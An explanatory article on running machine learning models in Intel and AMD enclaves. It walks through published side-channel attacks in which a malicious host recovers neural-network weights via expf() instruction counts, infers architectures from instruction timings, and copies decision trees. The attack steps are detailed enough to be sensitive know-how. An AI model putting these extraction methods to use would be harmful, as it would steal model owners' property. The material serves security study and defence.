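# Machine learning models in enclaves: the limits of confidentiality and the case for side-channel validation

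## What does an enclave promise the owner of a model and its users?

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. Encryption has long protected files on a disk and messages crossing a network, but a program normally needs readable data to compute, and whoever runs the machine can then copy that data. Intel and AMD have built processors that reduce this risk with enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). An enclave is a region of a computer that the processor encrypts and isolates from the machine's operating system.

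An enclave is meant to keep both a machine learning model and its users' data confidential. A trained model can be expensive to make, and its owner may want to run it in a rented data centre or on a customer's premises without handing over a copy. Users may send the model medical records or private messages that they do not want the data centre's staff to read. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues list Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft's Azure among those that have built or explored such systems.

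The operator of the machine cannot read an enclave's memory but can see side effects of the computation, such as which parts of memory it accesses and when. Researchers have used these side effects to recover the weights of models and the prompts of users. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) therefore call for checking machine learning code as strictly as cryptographic code already is.

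### Weights, activation functions and tokens

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) write it as a function f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ is the set of parameters. Training adjusts θ to bring the outputs close to the right answers. Inference applies the trained function to new inputs.

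The calculation runs through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, its bias. An activation function φ then bends the result, which lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Relu, a common activation function, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1.2 and a bias of 0.3, the inputs 2 and 1 give a sum of 0.1, which relu returns unchanged. The inputs 1 and 1 give −0.4, so relu returns 0. Other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, use exponentials.

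The owner of a model paid to train its weights and biases. The architecture (the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the activation functions) is separate information and is sometimes public.

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens before the network starts, and the network produces its reply one token at a time. Hornetz and colleagues point out that tokenization typically runs on the computer's main processor, even when a graphics processor does most of the arithmetic.

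### Who has to trust whom

The weights belong to the model's owner, and the prompts and replies belong to the user. The third party is the host, meaning the machine's operating system or hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and whoever controls it. Mo and colleagues describe these parties as mutually mistrusting, and an enclave may have to protect the weights, the prompts and replies, or both.

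Suppose a software company installs its model in an enclave on a bank's own servers. The bank is then both user and host, so its data stay on its own servers, and the enclave serves only to keep the bank from reading the weights. The company has to trust the processor's maker and the code it placed in the enclave, but not the bank's administrators, at least as far as reading memory goes.

In a cloud service, the user also has a secret, the prompt, to keep from both the cloud provider and the model's owner. The enclave shuts out the cloud provider, but the owner's code runs inside it and handles the prompt in readable form. The hardware doesn't stop that code from copying the prompt into a log and sending it out. The user therefore has to trust the processor's maker, and either the model's owner or someone who has inspected the code the owner installed.

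### SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program. The developer moves the code that handles secrets into the enclave and leaves the rest outside with the operating system. According to Intel's product page, no software outside the enclave can read or write its memory, whatever that software's privileges, and anyone who taps the memory chips gets only ciphertext. Intel has dropped SGX from its processors for personal computers, but Spielman and colleagues note that its Xeon server chips still widely support it.

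The two newer designs enclose a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, so an owner can move existing software in without splitting it. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), gives each virtual machine its own temporary encryption key. The hypervisor has to go through the TDX module, a piece of Intel-signed software, to assign memory to the virtual machine or schedule its work. If the hypervisor tries to read the private memory directly, the memory controller returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

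AMD introduced encrypted memory for virtual machines in 2016 with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). In 2017, SEV-ES extended the encryption to the registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values in use. AMD (2020) then set out SEV-SNP, which adds integrity, because encryption alone does not stop a hypervisor from restoring an old copy of some memory or swapping one piece for another. SEV-SNP checks accesses against a table of who owns each piece, so the virtual machine either reads the value it last wrote or gets an error. The hypervisor can still read the ciphertext, but *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes an option on current AMD processors that hides it.

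All three designs hide the contents of memory and registers from the host. They differ in how much software the enclave contains and in what the host gets when it tries to read those contents.

### From encrypted weights to an encrypted answer

A typical deployment of a language model in a confidential virtual machine goes as follows.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and uploads them to the host's storage. The program that will run the model goes up unencrypted, because the machine has to start from something it can read. AMD warns that this starting image should contain no secrets.
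2. The host starts the enclave, and the processor measures it by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the image changes. AMD's measurement covers the contents of the first pages of memory and the addresses where they sit. The SGX equivalent is a 256-bit hash of the code, the initial data, their order and position, and the access rights of each page.
3. The program inside the enclave generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. It then requests a report from the hardware that holds the measurement, a hash of the public key and a random number chosen by the owner, which shows that the report is fresh. On AMD machines the Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, signs the report. On Intel machines a special SGX enclave signs it, for TDX as well as for SGX.
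4. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected value. The owner also checks the firmware versions, and makes sure that debugging is off, since the hardware does not protect the memory of an enclave in debug mode.
5. The owner encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. The host carries the message without being able to open it. The program in the enclave recovers the key and decrypts the weights.
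6. A user opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. A careful user checks the attestation first.
7. The prompt arrives, the tokenizer cuts it up, and the network computes a reply. Weights and text exist in readable form only inside the processor, which encrypts whatever it sends out to the memory chips.
8. The program encrypts the reply and passes it to the host, which sends it on to the user.

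A large model would also need a graphics processor, which comes with a threat model from Nvidia.

The signed statement in steps 3 and 4 is remote attestation. Intel's developer guide for SGX explains that the statement should include the public key because an owner who sets up the secure channel separately might send the secret to something other than the enclave that passed the check. An SGX enclave can then store the secret on disk, encrypted under a key that only the same enclave on the same processor can regenerate. Intel calls this sealing, and it means the owner doesn't have to repeat the procedure at every restart.

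Attestation establishes which code is running, but not whether the code is any good. A virtual machine with a back door yields a valid measurement of the version with the back door, because the measurement is "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues write. This is a small problem for the model's owner, who built the image and already has the expected value, but a real obstacle for users. A user who receives a correct signature over an unfamiliar hash has learned almost nothing unless someone has published the code behind the hash or vouched for it.

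The signature is also only as sound as the hardware and firmware beneath it. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues examined the TDX module together with Intel in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (2026). They found one flaw that let a hypervisor take over a confidential virtual machine completely, and four that leaked the module's own confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five, and the reviewers saw no sign that anyone had used them against Google's customers. Asad and colleagues write that researchers chained firmware flaws on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors to extract the secret at the root of attestation, which let them forge reports. Manufacturers patch such flaws, which break a stated guarantee, but that guarantee does not cover side channels.

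### What the host still controls

Somebody has to run the machine, and under all three designs that is still the host.

- The host schedules the enclave. It can pause a confidential virtual machine, resume it, move it to another computer or never run it at all.
- It controls interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop its current work and attend to something else. A host can time them to stop an enclave at chosen moments. With SGX, researchers have learned to stop the enclave after every single instruction, a technique known as single-stepping.
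- It allocates memory and decides which physical pages the enclave gets. It can withdraw a page and wait until the program needs it.
- It runs the storage. Intel's guide warns that a host may throw away data that an enclave wants to save and report that the write succeeded.
- It carries the network traffic, so it sees when encrypted messages come and go and how long they are.

With SGX, the host also makes the calls into the enclave. Intel tells developers to expect an attacker who calls any of the enclave's functions, in any order and with any inputs. Unless the code inside checks who sent each request, the host can give the model as many of its own inputs as it likes and watch the machine while the model processes them.

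The host of an enclave can watch for side channels. These are side effects of a computation, such as timing or memory use, that let an observer infer secrets. Power consumption and even sound can also reveal secrets, but a host that attacks only through software mostly uses memory and time.

A processor manages memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones page by page using tables. Whoever controls the tables can mark a page as absent. When the program next touches that page, the processor stops and reports a fault to the host, identifying the page. The host restores the page, marks others as absent, and so collects a sequence of page numbers. This is called a controlled channel. TDX transfers control of the relevant tables from the host to the TDX module, but Hornetz and colleagues still obtained a page-by-page record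 by using the module's own commands for managing memory.

The host can observe the enclave's memory use in finer detail through caches. A cache is a small, fast store on the processor that keeps copies of recently used memory in lines of 64 bytes. The enclave and the host share some caches. Memory that is already in the cache responds faster, so the host can work out which lines the enclave has used by measuring access times. A page contains 64 lines. If a model stores its weights as 32-bit numbers, a page holds 1,024 of them and a line holds 16.

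Both methods give the host a trace, a record of addresses and times, rather than the weights themselves. The trace leaks information only if it varies with a secret. Spielman and colleagues give two patterns to avoid: a lookup such as array[x] and a branch such as if(x) func(), where x depends on the secret. In the lookup, the address reveals x. In the branch, whether the function's page appears in the trace reveals whether x is true. The relu neuron above shows how a model can leak information this way. If the program takes one path for positive sums and another for the rest, a host that can tell the paths apart learns the sign of the sum, which depends on the weights.

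### What Intel and AMD leave to the developer

A threat model defines which attackers and attacks a protection should withstand and which are out of scope. AMD trusts its own hardware, the Secure Processor and the protected virtual machine. It assumes that all attached devices and all other software on the processor, including the hypervisor and other virtual machines, are malicious and may work together. According to Swidowski and colleagues' summary, Intel's TDX threat model likewise covers a hostile hypervisor, operating system and BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine).

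Both threat models cover confidentiality and integrity. They do not cover the availability of a confidential virtual machine, since a host can always decline to run it. AMD also excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine. This divides trust oddly, because the company that houses a cloud server usually also runs its hypervisor. As Asad and colleagues observe, the customer trusts that company with the hardware but not with the hypervisor.

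Intel states in its SGX developer guide that SGX "does not provide explicit protection from side-channel attacks" and that dealing with them is "the enclave developer's responsibility". Intel acknowledges that an attacker can see which memory pages an enclave uses, and suggests arranging sensitive code and data to fit within a single page. That may work for a small cryptographic routine, but not for a model whose weights fill thousands of pages. Intel adds on its product page that SGX is "not designed to handle side channel attacks or reverse engineering".

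AMD writes that side-channel attacks on the processor's data structures are "not specifically prevented by any hardware means", and that sensitive code "should be written in a way which helps prevent such attacks". Its table of threats marks cache attacks, page-access tracking and the reading of performance counters (the processor's tallies of events such as executed instructions) as unmitigated. SEV-SNP does offer optional protection against one kind of interference with branch prediction.

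AMD also declines to protect against fingerprinting, in which the host works out what software is running from its pattern of activity. The company's reason is that "typically the most sensitive information is the data itself". That is reasonable for a database, since few customers mind if the provider learns which version they use. It fits a proprietary model less well, because the sequence of operations reflects the architecture, which the owner may want to keep secret.

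Intel has added some defenses to TDX, including a countermeasure against single-stepping, but it has not changed who is responsible for side channels. Hornetz and colleagues report that the TDX threat model explicitly excludes side channels of this kind and leaves them to developers. The joint review by Google and Intel also set aside leaks of memory access patterns "despite the known risk". After Hornetz and colleagues recovered users' prompts from a TDX machine, Intel replied in an announcement, *TDXRay* (2026), that this type of attack "can be mitigated in software inside the TEE".

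AMD has responded in much the same way. Its bulletin *SNPeek* (2026) covers a research tool of the same name that traces side channels on SEV-SNP machines. AMD classes every technique in the tool's paper as "already known, documented, and out of scope behaviors", though it points to two features of its newer processors that close some of the leaks. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026), published in May, applies the same judgement to a further group of attacks. Both bulletins recommend that developers use constant-time algorithms, whose branches, memory addresses and variable-time instructions do not depend on secrets.

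A decent argument for splitting the work this way is that a processor cannot identify which of a program's branches depend on a secret, while the programmer can know this and write the program so that none do. Cryptographers have long written their libraries like this. Intel's *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* (2019), which the company's 2026 reply refers to, asks developers to keep control flow and memory access patterns the same whatever the secret data. It also asks them to verify the finished program in the environment where it will run, because a compiler may insert an early exit to speed up code written this way.

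Intel and AMD make "the developer" responsible for this work, but a model owner has usually written little of the code and has few ways of checking it. Intel advises most programmers to use libraries that experts have already hardened rather than attempt the work themselves, but the secrets this advice is meant to protect are mainly cryptographic keys and passwords. Somebody deploying a neural network usually takes the code from a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which calls a standard mathematics library. Spielman and colleagues describe those mathematical functions as "optimised for speed, not side-channel resistance". Hornetz and colleagues add that developers lack practical, general-purpose tools even to measure what their programs leak.

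## How can a malicious host recover weights from an SGX enclave?

A malicious host can recover weights by feeding chosen inputs to the model and counting the instructions the processor executes for each one. Spielman and colleagues did this to a small neural network in an SGX enclave and recovered every weight and bias in its first layer. They published the final version of the study in October 2025 at RAID, an academic symposium on attacks and defenses. Most earlier software-only attacks had revealed a network's architecture but not its weights.

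The host uses a controlled channel and single-stepping to follow the program through an ordinary routine for computing exponentials, without decrypting the enclave's memory. The routine takes different paths for different inputs, and in a neural network those inputs depend on the weights. Researchers had already used both techniques to attack cryptographic code.

### From page faults to instruction counts

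In a controlled-channel attack, the host marks memory pages as absent and records which ones the enclave then tries to access. *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) introduced the method with the example of a program that greets users by calling one function for men and another for women. If the two functions sit on different pages, the host can tell the user's gender from which page faults. Functions that share a page are harder to separate, because the host learns only the page number, not the exact address. Xu and colleagues told them apart by the pages the program had used just before, and a sequence of two or three pages was usually enough. They recovered whole text documents and the outlines of JPEG images, each from a single run of a program.

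Page faults don't reveal what happens within a page. For example, a loop that counts the letters in a word might have its code on one page and the word on another. The host has to leave both pages available for the loop to advance, so it sees no further faults and can't tell from the trace whether the word has three letters or thirty.

Single-stepping fills this gap. The host sets a processor timer to go off just after the enclave resumes. The interrupt stops the enclave after one instruction, and the host checks which pages that instruction used, then repeats the process. Researchers can do this with SGX-Step, an open-source tool.

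To count instructions exactly, the host has to know that each step covered one instruction. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 97% of the interrupts in the tool's original tests arrived during the first instruction. The rest came before the enclave had made any progress. The host can recognize these because the processor sets an "accessed" mark in the page table only if an instruction has completed. *CopyCat* (Moghimi, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2020) discarded these empty steps and counted several million enclave instructions without noise. It also combined the counts with the sequence of pages to produce the kind of trace that the attack on weights needs.

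The technique is somewhat less reliable in practice. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), who also single-stepped neural networks in SGX, warn in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that one step can sometimes cover several instructions. Spielman and colleagues' published log of their own attack lists four incomplete traces in 1,439 runs and no steps that varied unpredictably. Since the attacker knows roughly how long each part of a trace should be, it can discard a bad trace and repeat the run.

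Intel's engineers accept that exact single-stepping works. Several of them wrote *AEX-Notify* with Constable and colleagues, which describes a defense that an enclave has to switch on. Single-stepping also works on AMD's confidential virtual machines, for which Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues (2023) built a similar tool in *SEV-Step A Single-Stepping Framework for AMD-SEV*.

### Why expf() gives away its input

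The function expf() computes eˣ for a 32-bit number x, and activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh rely on functions like it. The version in SGX's own small standard library is derived from code Sun Microsystems wrote in 1993. Spielman and colleagues counted 11 different ways it can return a result.

Most of these cases save time. The largest value a 32-bit floating-point number can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, or roughly e⁸⁸·⁷². If x is above about 88.72, the function reports an overflow after only 17 instructions, without calculating eˣ. If x is below about −103.97, eˣ is too close to zero to represent, and the function stops after 18 instructions. It also takes a shortcut when x is within 2⁻²⁸ of zero, because eˣ is practically 1.

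For all other inputs, the function has to calculate the exponential. It subtracts a multiple of the natural logarithm of 2 from x, computes the exponential of the small remainder and multiplies the result by a power of two. It skips the subtraction if x is within about 0.35 of zero, and uses a simpler subtraction if x is between about 0.35 and 1.04 from zero. Each path runs a different number of instructions, so a host that counts instructions learns which range x is in.

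A range alone gives the host little information, but the boundary between two ranges, which Spielman and colleagues call a threshold, is an exact number. Suppose a program multiplies the host's input by a hidden constant c and passes the product to expf(). The host tries an input of 1 and sees an ordinary calculation, then tries 10 and sees the 17 instructions of an overflow. The product must therefore cross the overflow threshold, 88.72168, at some input between 1 and 10.

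The host finds the crossing by binary search: it tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing and repeats. If the count changes at an input of 3.2164, then

3.2164 × c = 88.72168, so c = 88.72168 / 3.2164 ≈ 27.584

The host has recovered c without seeing what expf() returned. The attack on a neural network also doesn't require seeing the model's answers, so it works even when the enclave encrypts them.

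### From one constant to a whole neuron

A neuron's sum contains several weights and a bias, so a single threshold crossing gives the host one linear equation in several unknowns. If a neuron has two weights and a bias, the host needs three such equations to recover them.

The neuron in the earlier example had weights of 0.5 and −1.2 and a bias of 0.3. Suppose it uses expf() as its activation function and the host doesn't know these values. The host holds the second input at zero and raises the first until the function overflows, which happens at 176.843. It then lowers the first input until the function underflows, at −208.544. Finally it sets the first input to zero and raises the second, which leads to an underflow at 86.893 because the weight is negative. The three results are:

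176.843 w₁ + b = 88.722
−208.544 w₁ + b = −103.972
86.893 w₂ + b = −103.972

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 385.387 w₁ = 192.694, so w₁ is 0.5. The first equation then gives b = 0.3, and the third gives w₂ = −1.2, up to rounding.

The equations must use at least two different thresholds. If every equation had 88.722 on the right-hand side, weights of zero and a bias of 88.722 would satisfy them all, and the host could not tell this false solution from the true one. The host can avoid this problem by using both the overflow and the underflow threshold.

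In the actual attack, Spielman and colleagues set the other inputs to small random numbers instead of zero. By drawing new numbers, they could produce as many independent equations as they liked. They ran two phases for each neuron.

1. Calibration finds the sign of each weight and a starting point for the search. The attacker sets one input to a large value, such as 1,000, and keeps the rest small. An overflow means that the weight is positive, and an underflow means that it is negative. If neither occurs, the attacker multiplies the large value by ten and tries again.
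2. The binary search then narrows down a threshold crossing for each equation, starting from the values that calibration found. With one equation for each weight and one for the bias, the attacker solves the system by ordinary linear algebra.

The printed log covers an attack on one neuron with 11 inputs. An input of 1,000 exposed a weight of 0.0936 because it produced a sum of about 93.6, above the function's overflow threshold of 88.7. A weight of −0.0936 needed an input of 10,000 because −93.6 does not reach the underflow threshold. After 14 calibration runs, the search recovered all 11 weights to about seven decimal places and the bias to about five.

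### The experiment on 1,200 parameters

Spielman and colleagues trained a regression network to predict insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons, each with 11 weights and a bias, for a total of 1,200 parameters. These neurons used expf() directly as their activation function, an unusual choice that the researchers made because it shows the leak most clearly. They did not attack the second layer of 10 neurons or the final single neuron, which used functions based on relu. Multiplying out the layer sizes gives another 1,021 parameters in those two layers, so the attack covered 54% of the model.

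The researchers ran the model with TensorFlow Microlite, a version of Google's TensorFlow for very small devices. The full TensorFlow needs many operating system services that an SGX enclave doesn't provide. They compiled the library and the model into a single enclave program and used SGX-Step to record every page access.

The host could recognize the layer by its pattern of page accesses, even though the trace did not show function names. The framework's code and expf() were on different pages, and the program switched from one to the other and back once for each neuron, always in the same order. Runs of 18 instructions on another page marked the start and end of the layer. Each run of the model therefore gave the host a separate instruction count for each of the 100 neurons, although the search used only one neuron's count at a time.

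The number of runs follows from a short formula:

Q = P × N × S

Here P is the number of unknowns per neuron, N is the number of neurons and S is the number of steps in each binary search, which the study calls the search depth. With P = 12 and N = 100, a search of 20 steps takes 24,000 runs and one of 55 steps takes 66,000. Calibration adds comparatively little to these totals. The log records 1,439 runs in 953 seconds, or about two thirds of a second each. At that pace, 24,000 runs take under four and a half hours and 66,000 take about twelve.

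The next table gives the errors that Spielman and colleagues report, converted to percentages of the true values, and the number of runs, calculated from the formula.

| Search depth | Runs | Average error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,000 | 603% | 84,409% |
| 10 | 12,000 | 284% | 78,627% |
| 15 | 18,000 | 27% | 15,604% |
| 20 | 24,000 | 0.80% | 450% |
| 25 | 30,000 | 0.054% | 25.5% |
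| 30 | 36,000 | 0.039% | 15.1% |
| 55 | 66,000 | 0.042% | 14.7% |

The abstract highlights an average error below 1% at depth 20, but at least one parameter was wrong by a factor of several. If the 0.8% average covers all 1,200 parameters, this one error accounts for almost half of it, so the typical error was smaller than 0.8% and a few were much larger. Spielman and colleagues suspect that the worst errors come from neurons with very small weights, or with a mixture of very large and very small ones, where rounding distorts the solution of the equations.

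Large percentage errors matter less on tiny weights. A weight of 0.001 recovered as 0.0055 is off by 450% but hardly changes the neuron's sum unless its input is large. The researchers also argue that high precision may be unnecessary, since many models still work well with weights rounded to 8-bit integers. This is plausible, but the study measures errors in the parameters, not in the predictions of a rebuilt network, so it doesn't show how good a copy the attacker would have at depth 20.

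Depth 30 is a better tradeoff than either of the two headline settings. It takes 50% more runs than depth 20 and cuts the maximum error from 450% to 15%. The remaining 25 steps add almost no accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect from 32-bit numbers, because near 177 they can only change in steps of about 0.000015, and about 26 halvings of a range of 1,000 already reach that size. Extra equations help more than extra steps at this stage. Adding three per neuron reduced the maximum error at depth 25 by 28%.

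The study's introduction reports a final precision of more than five decimal places after 55 steps, but its results section reports three or more. For the layer as a whole, the lower figure fits the table better.

Spielman and colleagues cite a 2016 attack that copies a model through its public interface alone and needs about 100 queries per parameter, compared with 20 for their side-channel attack. That baseline is now out of date, because Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) recover weights and biases from queries for sigmoid and many other activation functions in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*. Unlike the 2016 method, the side-channel attack works without the attacker seeing any output.

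### Why deeper layers resist

The host directly controls only the first layer's input. Each later layer receives the previous layer's output, so the host has to work out which model inputs will produce the values it wants at that layer.

This is possible in principle once the attacker has solved the first layer. Suppose W is the table of that layer's weights, b its biases and φ its activation function. To make the layer output a chosen set of targets, the attacker reverses the calculation:

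input = (φ⁻¹(target) − b) × W⁻¹

It applies the inverse of the activation function to the targets, subtracts the biases and undoes the multiplication by the weights. Spielman and colleagues call this unwrapping a layer. The inverse has to exist, at least approximately, and the targets have to be values the layer can produce.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet. A sigmoid neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, whatever input the host sends. If four such neurons feed a neuron in the next layer and its bias is zero, the four weights would have to add up to more than 88.7 before expf() could overflow. Weights are usually far smaller than that. ReLU has no upper limit, so it can output large values, but never negative ones.

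The researchers tried this on a second network, trained to multiply two numbers. It had two inputs, a first layer of four sigmoid neurons, a second layer of eight and a final relu neuron. TensorFlow Lite's own sigmoid code also has branches, returning 1 immediately for sums above about 16.6 and using a shorter formula for sums below −9. The attack used these thresholds instead of those in expf() but was otherwise unchanged.

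The attack also recovered the 12 parameters in the smaller network's first layer. At depth 30, the average error was 0.004% and the maximum was 0.045%. At depth 20, the average error was 7%, higher than for the larger network, and the maximum was 80%. The promised error of 1% at depth 20 therefore does not hold for every model.

In the second layer, the host could no longer force an overflow and had to use the six thresholds of expf() near zero, which lie between about −1.04 and 1.04. It found them with a slower method, a grid search, which moves one input through a wide range in small steps until the instruction count changes. A binary search then locates the crossing precisely. If the steps are too large, the grid search can miss a narrow range.

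Spielman and colleagues could not solve for the parameters of the first neuron in the second layer, even though it has only five unknowns and they obtained 35 crossings. The paths near zero are symmetrical, so sums of 0.5 and −0.5 take the same number of instructions, and each crossing reveals the size of the sum but not its sign. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the bias would leave all these sizes unchanged, so more crossings of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity. In the first layer, calibration resolved it by forcing each neuron to overflow or underflow.

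Attacks that use different equipment also target the first layer. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes an attempt to recover a weight from a microcontroller's power consumption. It targets the first weight of the first layer because the attacker chooses the number that this weight multiplies, whereas the inputs to later layers are generally unknown until the attacker has recovered the earlier layers.

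How much an attacker can recover therefore depends on the model. Layers with many neurons can produce larger sums, so Spielman and colleagues suggest that denser networks are more exposed. They also propose an untested combined attack, in which the attacker copies the recovered first layer into a new network, freezes it, and trains the remaining layers on the original model's inputs and outputs. The attacker would then need to see the outputs as well.

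### What the attacker has to have

The attacker needs full control of the operating system, which an enclave is supposed to withstand, but doesn't need physical access to the machine. The bank in the earlier example fits this description well because it can also send the model any inputs it likes. To do the same, a cloud provider would have to become a customer of the service, or call the enclave's functions directly if the code inside accepts such calls.

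Knowledge of the code is also a modest requirement. Spielman and colleagues assume that the attacker has the enclave's source code but not the weights, which is the normal situation with SGX. They dismiss hiding the code as "security through obscurity". The attacker also needs the model's architecture, which Park and colleagues later recovered from SGX enclaves by timing individual instructions, with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy depending on the software library.

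The attacker must also be free to choose inputs, which is a more serious condition. The attack sends numbers such as 1,000 or 10,000 into a model that may expect values around 1. Many real systems first normalize their inputs to a standard range. Spielman and colleagues concede that this might defeat the fast search and leave only partial recovery by grid search.

If each of the 11 inputs to the neuron in their log had to stay between −1 and 1, the neuron's sum could never be more than about 1.86 from zero. That is too small to cause overflow or underflow, but large enough to cross the thresholds at 0.35 and 1.04. The first layer would then have about the same protection as the second layer of the multiplication network, which leaked the sizes of sums but not their signs.

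Normalization gives even this limited protection only if code inside the enclave clips inputs to the permitted range. If a program outside the enclave rescales the inputs, the host can skip it. If the enclave only divides each input by a fixed number, the host can send larger inputs. Quantized models, which work with small integers, limit the attacker in a similar way, because a binary search over 256 possible values ends after eight steps.

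Rate limits are the other obvious obstacle, since the attack takes tens of thousands of runs. Spielman and colleagues agree that limits or a check for suspicious use would make it harder. But 24,000 runs spread over a month is 800 a day, which would not stand out on a busy service. The enclave would also have to keep its own count on a machine whose operator can restart the enclave and discard its saved data.

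Their broader reply is that security should not depend on developers remembering to normalize inputs or slow down their service. They want the library code itself to stop leaking, with the other measures as additions. That is a fair position for library maintainers, who cannot know how others will use their code. A company deciding today whether its own model is at risk can reasonably treat strict input limits as reducing that risk, but not as proof that nothing leaks.

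Model size is the main limit on the result. Q grows with the number of parameters in the layer, and each run takes longer on a bigger model. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,000 neurons, an ordinary size in a large language model, would need about 900 million runs at depth 20. A language model also takes in tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so its user can't directly input a number such as 176.843. Spielman and colleagues did not test language models or the networks commonly used for images, and they leave both to future work.

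### Decision trees have no deeper layers

David Oswald, one of the four researchers, later worked with a new group to attack a different kind of model. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) extract decision trees, which are common in medicine and credit scoring. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one input with a stored number. Each answer determines the next test or, at the end, the prediction.

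This structure lacks the protection that deeper layers have, because the host's inputs reach every test unchanged. If the host can see which way the program branches at each test, it can adjust one input at a time until the branch changes, which reveals the stored number.

Sander and colleagues first tested their search procedure on ten trees trained on public datasets, and the copies agreed with the originals on every prediction. A tree with 17 nodes took 55 queries, and the largest, with 469 nodes, took 20,632. They then showed they could obtain the record of branches from real enclaves. On an AMD server, they single-stepped a confidential virtual machine and read the processor's performance counters after each step. On a current Intel Xeon 6 server, they instead used the processor's history of recent branches.

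The attack is more limited on Intel. The branch history holds only the most recent 194 entries, and other code uses up more than half of them, so with the library mlpack the attack could follow trees only up to eleven levels deep. Four of the ten test trees were within that limit. The attack also depended on how the code was compiled. On SGX, the vision library OpenCV leaked in the required way only in its debug build, while on the AMD machine one of its normal release builds was vulnerable.

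## What else can the host learn about a protected model?

A malicious host can also work out a model's architecture, build a substitute that does the same job, copy a decision tree exactly, and find out which weights are zero. Researchers have done each of these through a different leak. Removing every branch that depends on the weights would stop only the attack on decision trees. The models they attacked were all far smaller than today's large language models.

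### Reading the architecture from instruction timings

The attacker in Spielman and colleagues' study had to know the model's architecture in advance to recover its weights. Park and colleagues obtain the architecture by single-stepping the model in an SGX enclave and timing every instruction, a method they call DNN Latency Sequencing. One timing reveals little, because most instructions take only a few processor cycles and the interruptions used for single-stepping add noise. But most functions in a machine learning library produce a distinctive pattern over a long series of timings.

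The attacker needs to know which library and version the model uses, and needs a copy of the enclave's program to study. To prepare, the attacker builds 300 random networks with the same library and single-steps them in SGX, using debug mode to see which instruction produced each timing. The attack itself has two stages.

1. A classifier, trained on the attacker's own networks, assigns every instruction in the victim's trace to a function in the library. Each type of layer calls its own series of functions, so their order reveals how many layers the model has and what they do. It can also reveal the activation function, because relu and tanh run different code.
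2. A statistical model then divides each function into basic blocks, which are stretches of code that run from start to finish without branching. The host counts how often a loop repeats the same block. In the library Darknet, for example, the code that adds the biases repeats one block for each of the layer's outputs, so three repetitions mean three outputs.

Park and colleagues tested the attack on 100 random image-recognition networks for each of three libraries. It found the right number of layers every time. On average, it identified 97.3% of a network's layer types and settings with Darknet, 96.4% with TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% with ONNX Runtime. The worst result for a single network was between 65.5% and 75%, depending on the library.

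The attack also made mistakes on two standard networks, LeNet and VGG-7. It identified all their layer types, but got settings wrong in two of LeNet's layers and one activation function wrong in VGG-7. An attacker would therefore often know nearly all of the network's design but have to guess a few details.

Recovering a model's architecture, even imperfectly, helps with other attacks. Park and colleagues built a network with the architecture they had recovered from LeNet, altered 500 images slightly to mislead it, and gave the same images to the original LeNet, which misclassified 57.8% of them. Images prepared on four well-known networks with other architectures misled LeNet at most 34% of the time.

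Constant-time code would not hide the architecture if its developers treated only the weights as secret. The functions a program calls and the number of times it repeats a loop depend on the layers and their sizes, not on the weights. To hide them, the owner would have to make different networks run the same instructions, for instance by padding every layer to a common size, which wastes computation. Many owners don't need to do this because they use a published architecture. Park and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, but they expect the method to work on other kinds.

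### How encrypted memory reveals repeated values

The host of an AMD confidential virtual machine has another source of information, the encrypted memory itself. A processor could make every ciphertext look new by mixing a fresh number into the encryption at each write. It would have to store all these numbers, however, and *Obelix* points out that this does not scale to virtual machines with gigabytes of memory. AMD's memory controllers therefore encrypt deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, write the calculation as:

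c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

Here v is the value, c is the ciphertext, P is encryption with the virtual machine's secret key, and m is a mask that the processor computes from the address. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 wherever two strings of bits differ.

A four-bit example shows the effect. Suppose the program writes v = 1010 to an address whose mask is 0110. XOR gives 1100. If P turns 1100 into 0011, a second XOR with the mask gives the ciphertext 0101. The host sees 0101 every time the program writes 1010 to this address. At an address with the mask 0001, the first XOR turns the same value into 1011. If P turns that into 1000, the ciphertext is 1001. The host therefore can't tell from the ciphertexts that the two addresses hold the same value, but it can tell when a value returns to the same address.

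The host can't reverse P, but it can compare the ciphertext before and after each write. If the ciphertext is unchanged, the program has written the same value twice. Software can't exploit this ciphertext side channel on SGX or TDX, or on AMD machines that hide the ciphertext from the host.

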